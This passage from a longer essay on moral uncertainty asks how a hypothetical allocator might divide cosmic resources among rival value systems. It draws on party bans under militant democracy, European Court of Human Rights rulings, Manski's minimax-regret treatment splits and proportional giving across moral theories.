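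If the investigators can't check a claim, the allocator might discount it. Suppose it has learned that both sides usually add 300 points. It cuts A's reported gap from 420 to 120 and V's from 450 to 150, and V gets 5/9, just as it would with honest reports. But if A's gap really is 420 and its advocates report it truthfully, the discount still cuts it to 120. V then gets 5/9 (about 56%), when honest reports from both sides would have given it 26%. Advocates who expect the discount also have a reason to add 600 points next time.

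### Militant democracy

Democracies face a smaller version of this problem when they decide whether to let an extremist party compete for power. Parties that call for a ban may be right about the danger, and they may also hope to win the banned party's voters.

*Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights, I* (Loewenstein, 1937) made the classic case for such bans. Loewenstein argued that fascism was less an ideology than a technique for gaining power. Fascists used free speech, elections and parliamentary seats to make democracy unworkable, and democrats let them because excluding anyone seemed to violate democratic principles. He compared the machinery of democracy to a Trojan horse and concluded that "Democracy must become militant".

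The danger he warned of was real, but his article also contains evidence that fascists gained from raising alarms of their own. He wrote that the battle cry of saving Western civilisation from Bolshevik chaos had proved invaluable in every country that went fascist. Some of the governments he classed as authoritarian were supposedly defending their countries against fascist movements.

The article also shows that bans sometimes fail and that voters can defeat a dangerous party without a ban. After Czechoslovakia dissolved the German National Socialist party, Konrad Henlein rebuilt it under another name, and in 1935 it won more votes than any other party. In Belgium, the fascist Rexists won over 10% of the vote in 1936, but the governing parties badly beat the Rexist leader in a Brussels by-election the next year. *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights, II* presents Finland as a country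 where strong measures against extremists worked.

Loewenstein argued that "constitutional scruples" should no longer prevent restrictions on democratic freedoms when the aim is to save those freedoms (quoted in Ginsburg and Huq, 2018, *Democratic Erosion and Militant Democracy*). He called such measures "authoritarian democracy", and The Loop's *Democratising militant democracy?* takes the phrase as a sign of how weakly he had justified them.

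### How often democracies ban parties

*Germany no longer bans extremist parties* (Bourne and Casal Bértoa, 2017) describes party bans as a last resort, but they are still fairly common. Bourne reports on Verfassungsblog that 20 of the 37 European democracies the two surveyed banned more than 50 parties in total between 1945 and 2015.

Half of the 52 bans analysed were against parties that could win at most one or two per cent of the vote, which doesn't suggest that governments were mainly removing strong competitors. But 14 of the banned parties were large enough to affect national or regional politics. Twenty-three of the bans happened in incomplete democracies, which hold fairly free elections but protect rights poorly, and Turkey accounted for 16 of the 52.

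These figures can't show how many alarms were false, because nobody can observe what a banned party would have done. The survey also leaves out failed attempts, so it doesn't show how often politicians asked for a ban and a court refused.

### Two judgments from Strasbourg

*United Communist Party of Turkey and Others v. Turkey*, decided by the European Court of Human Rights in 1998, concerned a party dissolved on almost no evidence that it was dangerous. The party formed on 4 June 1990. Ten days later, while it was preparing for a general election, a state prosecutor asked Turkey's Constitutional Court to dissolve it. The Turkish judges rejected the claim that the party wanted one class to dominate the others. They dissolved it anyway, because its name contained the word "communist" and because they thought its programme encouraged Kurdish separatism, although the programme called for a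 peaceful and democratic solution to the Kurdish question.

The European judges ruled unanimously that Turkey had violated the party's freedom of association. The party had not started its activities, and the judges saw no concrete evidence that it was a real threat. But their ruling came more than six years after the dissolution, which had transferred the party's assets to the Treasury and barred its founders from running another party. The founders received some of their legal costs but no damages. The Council of Europe's *United Communist Party of Turkey and Seven Other Cases Against Turkey* (2007) covers this judgment and others about parties that Turkey dissolved between 1991 and 1997.

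In *Refah Partisi v. Turkey* (2003), the court accepted a ban on Refah, an Islamist party that had won about 22% of the vote in 1995 and led a coalition government for a year. Refah's official programme contained nothing undemocratic, but its leaders had proposed in speeches that different religious communities have separate legal systems, and some of its politicians had called for sharia or mentioned the use of force. The judges held that a state may act before such a party takes power and starts carrying out its plans, if the danger is well established and imminent.

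They asked whether there was plausible evidence that the danger was imminent, whether the party was responsible for its leaders' words and acts, and whether those words and acts gave a clear picture of an undemocratic society. This test is far more demanding than maximin, under which the mere possibility of a dictatorship would have been enough to ban both parties.

An opinion poll in January 1997 put Refah's support at 38% and forecast that it could reach 67% within about four years. The judges accepted that polls are uncertain but took this one as a sign that Refah might soon govern alone. It was sensible to consider Refah's popularity, because a party without voters can't carry out its plans, but rivals also gain most from banning a popular party. Refah argued that business and military interests were behind the case because its economic policy threatened them, but the judges found too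 little evidence for this. Even if Refah's enemies did act out of self-interest, their warning could still have been true.

### Bans after 2017

In 2017, Germany's Constitutional Court declined to ban the neo-Nazi NPD because, as Bourne and Casal Bértoa report, the party wasn't a serious enough threat. Under this approach, an extreme but weak party escapes a ban, so the judges mostly have to consider parties that are doing well.

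Rivals of the far-right AfD, which came second in the German election of February 2025, stand to gain by exaggerating the danger it poses. In May 2025, the domestic intelligence agency classified the party as a confirmed extremist organisation, then suspended the label within days while the party challenged it in court. In June, the Social Democrats, who had finished just behind the AfD, voted to prepare for a possible ban. Only the federal government or one of the two chambers of parliament can apply for a ban, and the party's rivals usually control these bodies. But the Constitutional Court decides whether to impose one, so the rivals who would gain from a ban don't judge the case for it.

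States can also ban organisations that don't run for election. Zeller writes in *Why democracies ban extremist organisations* that European states are increasingly doing so.

### Talking about emergencies

According to securitisation theory, which Barry Buzan and his colleagues developed, people securitise an issue when they present it as a threat to survival that justifies measures outside normal politics. Loewenstein, for example, claimed that a "virtual state of siege" confronted Europe's democracies (quoted in Croce 2024, *Democracy constrained or militant*), and inferred that governments should concentrate power and suspend fundamental rights.

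Bourne and Casal Bértoa suggest that securitisation might explain why democracies ban some extremist parties and leave similar ones alone, but they offer this as an idea for further research. The theory helps an allocator notice when someone is using urgency to avoid questions about evidence, but the allocator can't use it to determine whether an emergency is real, as it was in 1937.

### How far the analogy holds

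The most relevant similarity between party bans and the decision about V is that the people who warn of the danger often gain from the exclusion. Party bans also show that independent judges can reject a poorly supported warning and accept a better supported one.

But the Strasbourg judges had a standard to apply. They asked whether each party threatened democracy, which they treated as the only political system compatible with the European Convention on Human Rights. *Why and when democracies ban political parties* reports that courts in Spain, Ukraine, the United Kingdom and Germany have set different limits on what a democracy should tolerate, even though they share democracy as a value. The allocator has no such shared value, because theories A and B disagree about what counts as a catastrophe. If it adopted either theory's standard, it would settle the dispute before hearing the evidence.

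Exclusion from space could also be much harder to undo. Members of a banned party usually keep their vote, and they can sometimes regroup or win an appeal. Politicians who raise false alarms may lose credibility before the next election. If the allocator hands out galaxies permanently, it may never learn which alarms were false, and the groups that raised them will already own the galaxies.

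## Does dividing resources among many value systems limit the damage?

An allocator that can't tell true alarms from false ones might give every group some resources rather than rely entirely on its own judgement. Investors make a similar tradeoff when they hold both stocks and bonds. They avoid having all their money in the worse investment, but give up the chance of having it all in the better one.

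The economist Manski (2005) applies this idea to human lives in *Fractional Treatment Rules for Social Diversification of Indivisible Private Risks*. In his example, a new disease called x-pox is sweeping the world, and doctors have two treatments. One saves everyone who receives it, the other saves nobody, and each patient can have only one. Experts agree that one treatment has a 70% chance of being the cure and the other a 30% chance.

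If everyone gets the likelier treatment, there is a 70% chance that all of humanity survives and a 30% chance that all of it dies. If only a fraction *d* gets it, the survival rate is *d* with a probability of 0.7 and 1 − *d* with a probability of 0.3. The best fraction depends on how the planner values different survival rates:

- **Linear welfare:** each extra survivor counts the same. The expected survival rate is 0.7*d* + 0.3(1 − *d*), which is highest when *d* is 1, so everyone gets the likelier treatment.
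- **Logarithmic welfare:** each halving of the number of survivors is equally bad, and extinction is infinitely bad. The planner maximises 0.7 log *d* + 0.3 log(1 − *d*), which is highest when *d* is 0.7, so 70% of people get the likelier treatment and 30% get the other.

Manski says he would probably choose a function like the logarithm if he were the planner, or perhaps one that penalizes low survival rates even more. One of his candidates is −1/*s*², where *s* is the survival rate. With that function, the best split is about 57% to 43%.

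Only someone who decides for the whole population can spread the risk, because each patient takes a single treatment and either lives or dies. If people chose for themselves, they would all take the treatment more likely to work, and humanity would run a 30% risk of extinction.

### The share that keeps regret smallest

The 70/30 split uses the experts' probabilities. Manski also considers a planner who has no probabilities and instead minimises the greatest regret. He proves that when each of two options is better in some possible situation, this planner should normally mix them. This is true whether welfare is a linear, logarithmic or any other increasing function of the average outcome.

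As the planner moves people from one option to the other, the greatest regret from wrongly choosing the new option rises from zero, while the greatest regret from wrongly keeping the old one falls to zero. If both change smoothly, they are equal at exactly one point, and that split minimizes the planner's greatest regret. For x-pox, the split is even, because the rule doesn't account for one treatment being more likely to work.

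If V receives a share *s*, the allocator's regret is 120*s* if theory A is true and 150(1 − *s*) if theory B is true. These are equal when

*s* = 150/(120 + 150) = 5/9

V received this share when both sides reported their stakes honestly. With this share, the regret is about 67 whichever theory is true, whereas it could reach 120 under full inclusion and 150 under exclusion.

The outcome can still be bad even though dividing resources reduces regret. If V receives a 5/9 share, the future is worth about −47 on theory A and +13 on theory B, and if A is true, V's followers commit atrocities with more than half of all resources. But dividing does reduce the expected loss from ignoring credences. An allocator that is 99% sure of theory A expects about −46 from this division and −98 from including V fully, though it would still do far better by excluding V.

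Manski's planner fixes the fractions in advance. A lottery that used those fractions as probabilities would have the same expected regret, but the actual regret could be 120 or 150.

Manski (2009), in *The 2009 Lawrence R. Klein Lecture*, extends the result to many problems in which one person's treatment affects other people. He doesn't expect an equally simple result for three or more options. For example, if a third option were worth about −47 on theory A and +13 on theory B, the allocator could put everything into it and do as well as it would by dividing.

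Good evidence can also remove most of the reason to divide. Manski reports that when welfare is linear and a planner has results from a trial of a new treatment, under the sensible rules the planner gives the treatment to everyone if the number of successes is above some threshold, to nobody if it is below, and divides the population only if it is exactly at the threshold.

Something similar happens with V if a long period of reflection would identify the true theory 90% of the time. Without evidence, the allocator had to hedge by giving V 5/9 of all resources. To minimise its greatest expected regret now, it gives V everything if the reflection favours theory B and only about 2.4% if it favours theory A. This keeps the greatest expected regret below 15.

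### Splitting in proportion to credence

Kaczmarek and colleagues defend a principle of Proportionality, under which people should divide their resources among moral theories in proportion to their credence in each. In their example, Jane is giving away her fortune. One theory recommends paying for deworming pills for children in distant countries, and another recommends supporting local soup kitchens. If she had 60% credence in the theory that favours deworming, she would give 60% of the money to deworming and the rest to soup kitchens.

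Jane would rarely split her money if she maximised expected value. Suppose that, under each theory, a dollar spent on the charity it favours is worth five times as much as a dollar spent on the other. If *d*% of her money goes to deworming, the expected value is 0.6(100 + 4*d*) + 0.4(500 − 4*d*), or 260 + 0.8*d*. This is highest when all her money goes to deworming.

Kaczmarek and colleagues accept that expected value supports a proportional split only by coincidence, for example when the returns to each charity diminish at exactly the right rate. Returns diminish at that rate when welfare is logarithmic, which is why the x-pox planner's fractions equaled the two probabilities. Someone who splits by credence is therefore acting as if the first resources given to a theory mattered far more than the last.

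Proportional division gives V a share of 1 − *p*, where *p* is the credence in theory A. An allocator 99% sure of A gives V 1%, and the outcome is worth 18.8 if A is true. This avoids the worst fault of the 5/9 share, but it again requires a credence.

Jane's case also differs from V's because soup kitchens don't undo the work of deworming programmes. A supporter of either theory can therefore regard the other half of the money as merely wasted, whereas supporters of theory A think V's share does active harm.

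Kaczmarek and colleagues show how splitting resources can achieve nothing. This time Jane is equally torn between total utilitarianism and anti-natalism, which holds that creating people is gravely wrong. She can fund a fertility charity, which leads to two extra births, or a contraception charity, which prevents two. If she splits her money between them, the effects cancel out. Both theories assign some value to a third charity, which supplies mosquito nets. Kaczmarek and colleagues score giving everything to nets at 3 on both theories, and splitting the money between the rival charities at 0.

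They therefore treat the proportional shares as property that each theory's imagined representative can trade. Both representatives gain by pooling their money and buying nets. When they have nothing to trade, as in the choice between deworming and soup kitchens, the original split stands. It also stands between V's followers and their opponents unless someone finds a compromise.

### Diversification in philanthropy

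Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* describes how a large grantmaker divides money between causes according to how credible it finds each of four worldviews overall. A worldview here is a set of assumptions about what matters and how change happens. The four emphasise measurable gains in health and wellbeing, the prevention of global catastrophes, scientific and technological progress, and the interests of animals as well as people. The organisation accepts that dividing money this way will not do the most good by any single standard.

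The case against this policy is that philanthropists can take more risk than investors. An investor who puts everything into one stock may go bankrupt, but philanthropy has no equivalent of bankruptcy, so a donor could put everything into the worldview with the highest expected impact. Open Philanthropy, as the organisation was then called, raised this objection to its own policy in 2016.

Coefficient Giving answers that it has no neutral way to calculate which worldview that is. Campaigns against factory farming could look vastly more cost-effective than health programmes for people if animal suffering matters even a little, but they look worthless if it doesn't. More data won't settle the question, because the disagreement is about values.

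It also gives practical reasons to divide resources, which apply even if donors can compare worldviews. Each cause has only so many excellent projects, so a donor who concentrates on one cause will fund its weaker projects while strong ones elsewhere go unfunded. A donor who already works in several areas can also move money quickly when their opinions change.

These practical reasons are less useful for dividing galaxies. Total utilitarians don't run out of good projects, since on their view the billionth galaxy can hold as many happy lives as the first, and an allocator that hands out galaxies permanently can't move them later. The point about bankruptcy, however, favours caution here. An allocator that gives everything to the wrong group may leave nobody able to repair the mistake, whereas a foundation's mistake leaves other donors free to back a better worldview.

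### A certain loss or a gamble

Dividing resources can guarantee a disaster that a gamble might have avoided. Manski (2009), in *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, reconsiders x-pox without assigning any probabilities. Giving each treatment to half the population ensures that half of it dies, while giving everyone the same treatment might save them all or kill them all. He thinks one can "reasonably argue for either alternative".

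If the two treatments are equally likely to work, the expected number of deaths is the same with either policy. The choice then depends on whether losing the second half of humanity would be worse than losing the first. Many people would say so, because extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing.

The case for dividing is weaker with V. If theory A is true, an atrocity against a second billion victims isn't obviously worse than the same atrocity against the first billion. One might even think the most important difference is between a future with no atrocities and a future with some. Giving V a partial share leads to some atrocities if A is true and gives up part of the great good if B is true, so the allocator is certain to do something seriously wrong. Giving V everything or nothing leaves some chance of making no mistake.

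Dividing also means treating similar people differently. Manski replies that x-pox patients still have an equal chance of getting the cure if the planner assigns the treatments at random, and that democracies already accept this kind of equality in jury service and draft lotteries. Medical ethics also permits randomised trials when nobody knows which treatment is better. In *Diversified Treatment under Ambiguity*, Manski (2025) returns to the question of whether a society might prefer equal treatment.

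It is harder to claim that V's possible victims have equal chances, because V's followers might create them. Beings created this way would never have had a chance of living in someone else's galaxy, so choosing V's galaxies at random wouldn't be fair to them.

However, Manski sees a political advantage in dividing. Groups that could never agree on an all-or-nothing choice may be able to agree on a fraction. If they use minimax regret, they need to agree only on what might be true, not on how likely it is. He also suggests letting people trade what they receive, as companies trade pollution permits.

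### Starting with a small share

Manski's argument for dividing is stronger when the planner can revise the allocation later. If x-pox arrives in two waves, doctors can give each treatment to half of the early patients, see who survives, and save everyone in the second wave.

He turns this into a rule for repeated decisions, under which the planner minimises the greatest regret again each year using whatever has been learned. His example is a summer programme that prepares pupils for high school. Without it, pupils complete an average of 2.7 years of high school. At first, the average with the programme could be anything from 0 to 4 years, so the best fraction of pupils to enrol is

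(4 − 2.7)/(4 − 0) = 32.5%

After a year, 90% of the enrolled pupils have completed their first grade, which narrows the range to between 0.9 and 3.9 years and raises the fraction to 40%. As more results come in, the fraction rises to 50%, then 70%, then 100%. The planner uses the same rule each year to choose the best fraction for that year, so one year's pupils are never asked to sacrifice for later ones.

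An allocator could treat V similarly, starting with a few star systems and raising the limit as evidence accumulates. Manski suggests a rising limit like this for new drugs, instead of a single decision to approve or reject them. The allocator would learn whether V's followers keep their promises and whether their projects cause unintended suffering.

Giving V a trial share of resources would not show whether theory A or theory B is true. People agree on how to measure the summer programme's success, but two observers could agree about everything V's followers had built and still disagree about whether it was an atrocity. The trial share might also be hard to take back, since V's followers could use it to defend themselves.

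### A hundred candidates

Dividing resources protects much less when there are many value systems. Suppose there are *n* value systems, exactly one is correct, and resources used by the others are worth nothing. Suppose also that twice the resources do twice as much good. With equal shares, the correct system gets 1/*n* of the resources, and the future loses 1 − 1/*n* of its possible value whichever system is correct.

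When resources are divided equally, the loss is 50% with two value systems, 90% with ten and 99% with a hundred. No other division has a smaller maximum loss, because giving one system more means giving another less. An allocator that minimises its maximum regret among a hundred systems will therefore divide equally, but this lowers the maximum possible loss only from 100% to 99%.

If one of 100 value systems is correct and each is equally likely to be that one, giving all resources to a single system has the same expected value as dividing them equally. Giving everything to one system offers a 1% chance of a perfect future, while dividing guarantees 1% of a perfect future.

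The result is worse if the other groups do harm. Let *h* be the harm done by a badly used galaxy, as a fraction of the good done by a well used one. With equal shares, the future is worth 1/*n* − (1 − 1/*n*)*h*, which is positive only if *h* is below 1/(*n* − 1). For a hundred systems, the limit is about 1%. If *h* is even 2%, an empty universe would be better than an equal division.

Real value systems overlap more than this. If the hundred systems formed ten families, and the members of each family thought one another's projects almost as good as their own, the loss would be close to 90%. The calculation also gives no reason to pick one system, unless the allocator has some reason to think it more likely to be correct than the rest.

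### When a small share can do all the harm

We have assumed so far that a group with half the resources does half the harm, but some harms don't shrink in this way. Manski notes that governments could try out different rules on different producers of carbon emissions, but that emissions anywhere affect the climate of the whole planet. The effects of each rule would therefore not be confined to the producers it applied to.

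Kaczmarek and colleagues give another case, in which splitting resources between two goals achieves neither. A flood threatens ten giraffes in one mineshaft and twenty canaries in another, and there isn't enough time to block both shafts fully with bricks. Someone torn between saving the two groups might split the bricks between the shafts, but the water would then wash debris into both and kill all the animals.

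The worst case for an allocator would be a disaster that any group could cause from a single star system, such as a weapon that spreads from galaxy to galaxy. Smaller shares wouldn't help, because even the smallest would be enough to cause it. If each included value system independently has a 1% chance of causing the disaster, the chance that at least one of *n* value systems does so is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 10% for ten and 63% for a hundred. To keep the total risk at 1% with a hundred value systems, the allocator would have to reduce each one's risk to about 0.01%.

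How much division helps therefore depends on how the harm works:

| What a 1% risk means | One system has everything | A hundred systems have equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| A system may ruin only its own share | 1% chance of losing everything | An average loss of 1%, with almost no chance of losing more than 5% |
| A system may ruin everything, with a risk that falls in proportion to its share | 1% chance of losing everything | About a 1% chance of losing everything |
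| A system may ruin everything, however small its share | 1% chance of losing everything | About a 63% chance of losing everything |

The 63% figure depends on the risks being independent. If the danger comes from a technology that all the groups share, a hundred groups may be hardly more dangerous than one. The groups might also watch each other and prevent a disaster. A single group that owned everything would have nobody to restrain it, and its risk could be far above 1%.

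A harm of this kind also changes the answer for V. Suppose that any share makes the future worth −100 on theory A, perhaps because V's followers need only one galaxy to commit the worst atrocity they intend. The allocator's regret on theory A is then 120 for every share above zero. A share of 5/9 is as bad as full inclusion if A is true and worse if B is true, so the allocator has no reason to choose it. Manski's proof doesn't apply because it requires regret to change smoothly with the share, and this regret jumps as soon as V receives anything.

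### Theories that a small share satisfies

A small share of the universe would almost fully satisfy some moral theories but not others. In Forethought's essay on narrow targets, MacAskill and Moorhouse sort theories by two features. One is whether the theory is *bounded*, meaning it sets a limit on how good a future can be. The other, which matters for bounded theories, is how the theory combines good and evil.

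Total utilitarianism is unbounded and roughly linear. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so on this view an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would be worth one 20-billionth of the best feasible future.

On a bounded theory, extra resources add less and less value as the future approaches the limit. A theory that counts good and evil *jointly* subtracts the evil from the good and applies the limit to the difference. One that counts them *separately* applies one limit to the total good and another to the total evil, then subtracts.

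Whether we count good and evil jointly or separately can change which future is better. Suppose *x* units of good are worth *x*/(1 + *x*), so that value can never exceed 1. Forethought compares a future with 10 units of good and 1 of evil to one with 5 units of good and no evil. If we subtract the evil from the good before applying the formula, the mixed future is better, at 9/10 against 5/6. If we apply the formula to good and evil separately and then subtract, the mixed future is much worse, at 10/11 − 1/2, or about 0.41, against 5/6.

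The same formula can also apply to dividing the universe. In this example, the available resources could produce 10,000 units of good or evil. One group uses its share perfectly by its own standards, another may use 0.1% of all resources for what the first group considers evil, and any remaining resources produce neither. The table shows the value of the future as a percentage of the best possible value.

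| The group's theory | 1% share, no evil elsewhere | 1% share, 0.1% evil elsewhere | 99.9% share, 0.1% evil elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1% | 0.9% | 99.8% |
| Bounded, counted jointly | 99% | 99% | Almost 100% |
| Bounded, counted separately | 99% | 8% | 9% |

People with a linear theory need a large share of the resources, and a little evil elsewhere matters little to them unless they think evil weighs far more than good. People who count good and evil jointly need only a small share, provided that the evil elsewhere stays well below the good. People who count them separately also need only a small share, but even a small amount of evil elsewhere ruins the future for them, and a larger share can't make up for it.

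In a more realistic universe, the limit on evil is far stricter. Suppose that a flourishing society around one star is already halfway to the upper limit on value, and that the theory treats evil symmetrically. One solar system's worth of evil is then enough to prevent a mostly great future. MacAskill puts this at one part in 10²² of all resources. The share would be even smaller if the worst evils outweighed the greatest goods, as many people believe they do. Threats that are carried out could easily produce more evil than that.

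Some theories that place a limit on value are still hard to satisfy. If the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, including distant aliens, humanity can change the total only slightly. Over such a small change, a curve is almost a straight line, so the theory behaves like a linear one. A small share of resources is enough only if the limit applies to the difference humanity makes and is low enough for humanity to approach.

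Forethought doubts that such theories are correct, even when they weigh good and bad together. On that approach, a million galaxies of good could exactly cancel a million galaxies of evil, leaving a future no better than extinction. Adding one happy society around one star would then make that future mostly great, which seems absurd.

An allocator can still give these theories a small share without finding them very plausible, because this leaves most resources for other theories. Forethought recommends giving a small fraction of resources to views that are easy to satisfy. In the example with a hundred value systems, equal shares guaranteed only 1% of the best future if the correct theory was linear. If the correct theory is bounded and the other groups do no harm by its standards, the same shares achieve 99% of the best future under the formula above.

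For V, the prospects of a division depend on both theories:

- If theory B is bounded and V needs only 1% of the resources to come close to +80, while theory A is linear, a 1% share costs just 1.2 points on A. The allocator can nearly satisfy both sides.
- If theory A is bounded and counts evil separately, even 1% may be enough to ruin the future on A. The allocator would have to change what V's followers may do, since changing how much they own would achieve little.
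- If theory B is linear as well, a 1% share also gains only 1.5 of the 150 points at stake on B. Every share is then a disaster on at least one theory.

### Better ways to divide

Groups can gain if each takes the kinds of resources it values most instead of the same fraction of everything. Forethought expects some groups to want planets suitable for life and others to want beautiful regions left alone. Some may care most about places near Earth or about receiving resources soon, while others may be content to wait for distant galaxies.

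For example, one group might place 90% of its value on the Milky Way and 10% on everywhere else, while another values all 20 billion galaxies equally. If each gets half of every region, both achieve 50% of what they want. If the first group takes the whole Milky Way and the second takes the rest, the first achieves 90% of what it wants and the second almost 100%.

Distance can also keep some disasters from spreading. A war or a failed experiment in one galaxy may never reach another, especially if star systems are easier to defend than to conquer. The allocator's situation is then closer to one in which each group can ruin only its own share.

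But distance doesn't help when people object to what happens in another group's territory, wherever that territory is. Someone who thinks wild animals mostly lead miserable lives won't accept a galaxy of wilderness just because it is far away. If theory A is true, V's victims suffer as much in a remote galaxy as in a nearby one.

Groups could instead use the same resources for a *hybrid good*, which serves several aims at once. Forethought's example is a society whose members are both very blissful and very wise, which could satisfy people who value only bliss and people who mainly value wisdom. If two groups with linear theories each own half the universe, separate projects give each group 50% of what it wants. If both groups used all their resources for a hybrid that is 80% as good as each group's ideal, each would get 80%.

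Hybrids are hard to find for the linear theories that most need them. Forethought thinks that the best use of resources on such a theory is probably very specific, so a small change could lose most of the value. Groups with similar concerns may also find it especially hard to compromise. Two people who both care about worship but believe in different gods may have no act of worship they can share, though either could make a deal with someone who cares mainly about the environment.

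The compromise from the bargaining example, a modified version of V's projects, is one such hybrid. Its greatest regret is 20, compared with about 67 for the best division of the original projects. The allocator might therefore gain more by helping V's followers redesign their projects than by calculating their share precisely.

The timing of a bargain could matter too. Forethought points out that people whose wants are modest today might settle for the goods they care about most and let others have the rest. Once they are very rich, they may want ever more galaxies for their own sake and no longer be satisfied with a small share. They would agree to a smaller share in an early bargain, but it would divide the universe before anyone had much time to reflect on what to do with it.
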